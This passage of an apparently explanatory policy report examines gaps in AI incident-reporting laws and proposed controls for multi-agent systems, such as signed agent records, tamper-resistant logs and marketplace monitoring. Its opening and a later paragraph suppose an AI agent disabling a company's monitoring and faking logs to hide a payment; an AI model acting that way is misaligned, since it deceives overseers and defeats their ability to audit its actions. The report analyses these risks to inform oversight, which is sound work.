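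The state laws have another gap when a model deceives someone other than its developer. If the agent disabled the harness company's monitoring and faked a log to hide the payment, the definition might not cover it, because it refers to deception against the model's developer. Similarly, AISI did not develop the models it tested, so it would have had no duty to report under the state laws even if the agents had deceived it.

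If an agent caused a death, the laws would instead overlap. From January the company that made the model might have to report the same event to New York within 72 hours, to California within 15 days and to the EU under the AI Act. It might send all three reports without the harness company's trace, which could explain what happened. If the reports shared an incident number and listed the model, version, harness and tools, regulators could recognise them as one event and ask each supplier for its part of the record.

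### Controls for agents from different organisations

Companies can agree on some of this in advance. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) propose ways to do so in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for Australia's industry department that does not commit the government to any policy. The study distinguishes between agents that one organisation controls, agents from several organisations that follow agreed rules, and agents on the open internet with no common authority.

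For organisations that agree on rules, the study proposes a shared identity system that links each agent to a person or company. Each organisation would sign its agents' records and add them to a common log that nobody could alter unnoticed. If the wholesaler and its suppliers used the same online marketplace, an investigator could follow a disputed payment from one company to the next without guessing which records belonged together.

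But Reid and colleagues acknowledge that a signature shows who vouched for a record, not whether the record is true. The same limit applies to signed telephone calls. A company could unknowingly sign a log that its agent had faked. The system that records an agent's actions therefore has to be one the agent can't tamper with, and investigators should compare its records with those of the bank or website the agent dealt with.

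The study would also have participants write a joint plan for responding to data leaks before one happens, and require them to share incident reports. The marketplace could watch for patterns across all the agents and pause trading when something looked wrong. With the forty invoices, it would see dozens of firms redirecting payments to the same account. A waiting period before payments became final would give it time to warn the other firms.

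Most of these controls combine established practices from finance, cybersecurity and other fields, and there is little evidence yet of how well they work with AI agents. They could also tie companies to a vendor. Reid and colleagues warn that systems for identifying agents are vulnerable to lock-in, and that no institution is clearly responsible for making different vendors' systems work together. If the marketplace accepted only one vendor's identities, the wholesaler might have to leave the marketplace to change agents.

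The attack on Hugging Face happened on the open internet, where these controls are weakest. Organisations there can voluntarily adopt identity standards and share incident reports, but they can't make strangers do the same. The study also points out that companies have no common forum for stopping an incident that crosses several platforms, and that their legal protection for interrupting a service is unclear. If Hugging Face had asked Modal on 12 July to shut down the customer's application the agents were using, Modal would have had to decide whether to cut off its own customer based on another company's account.
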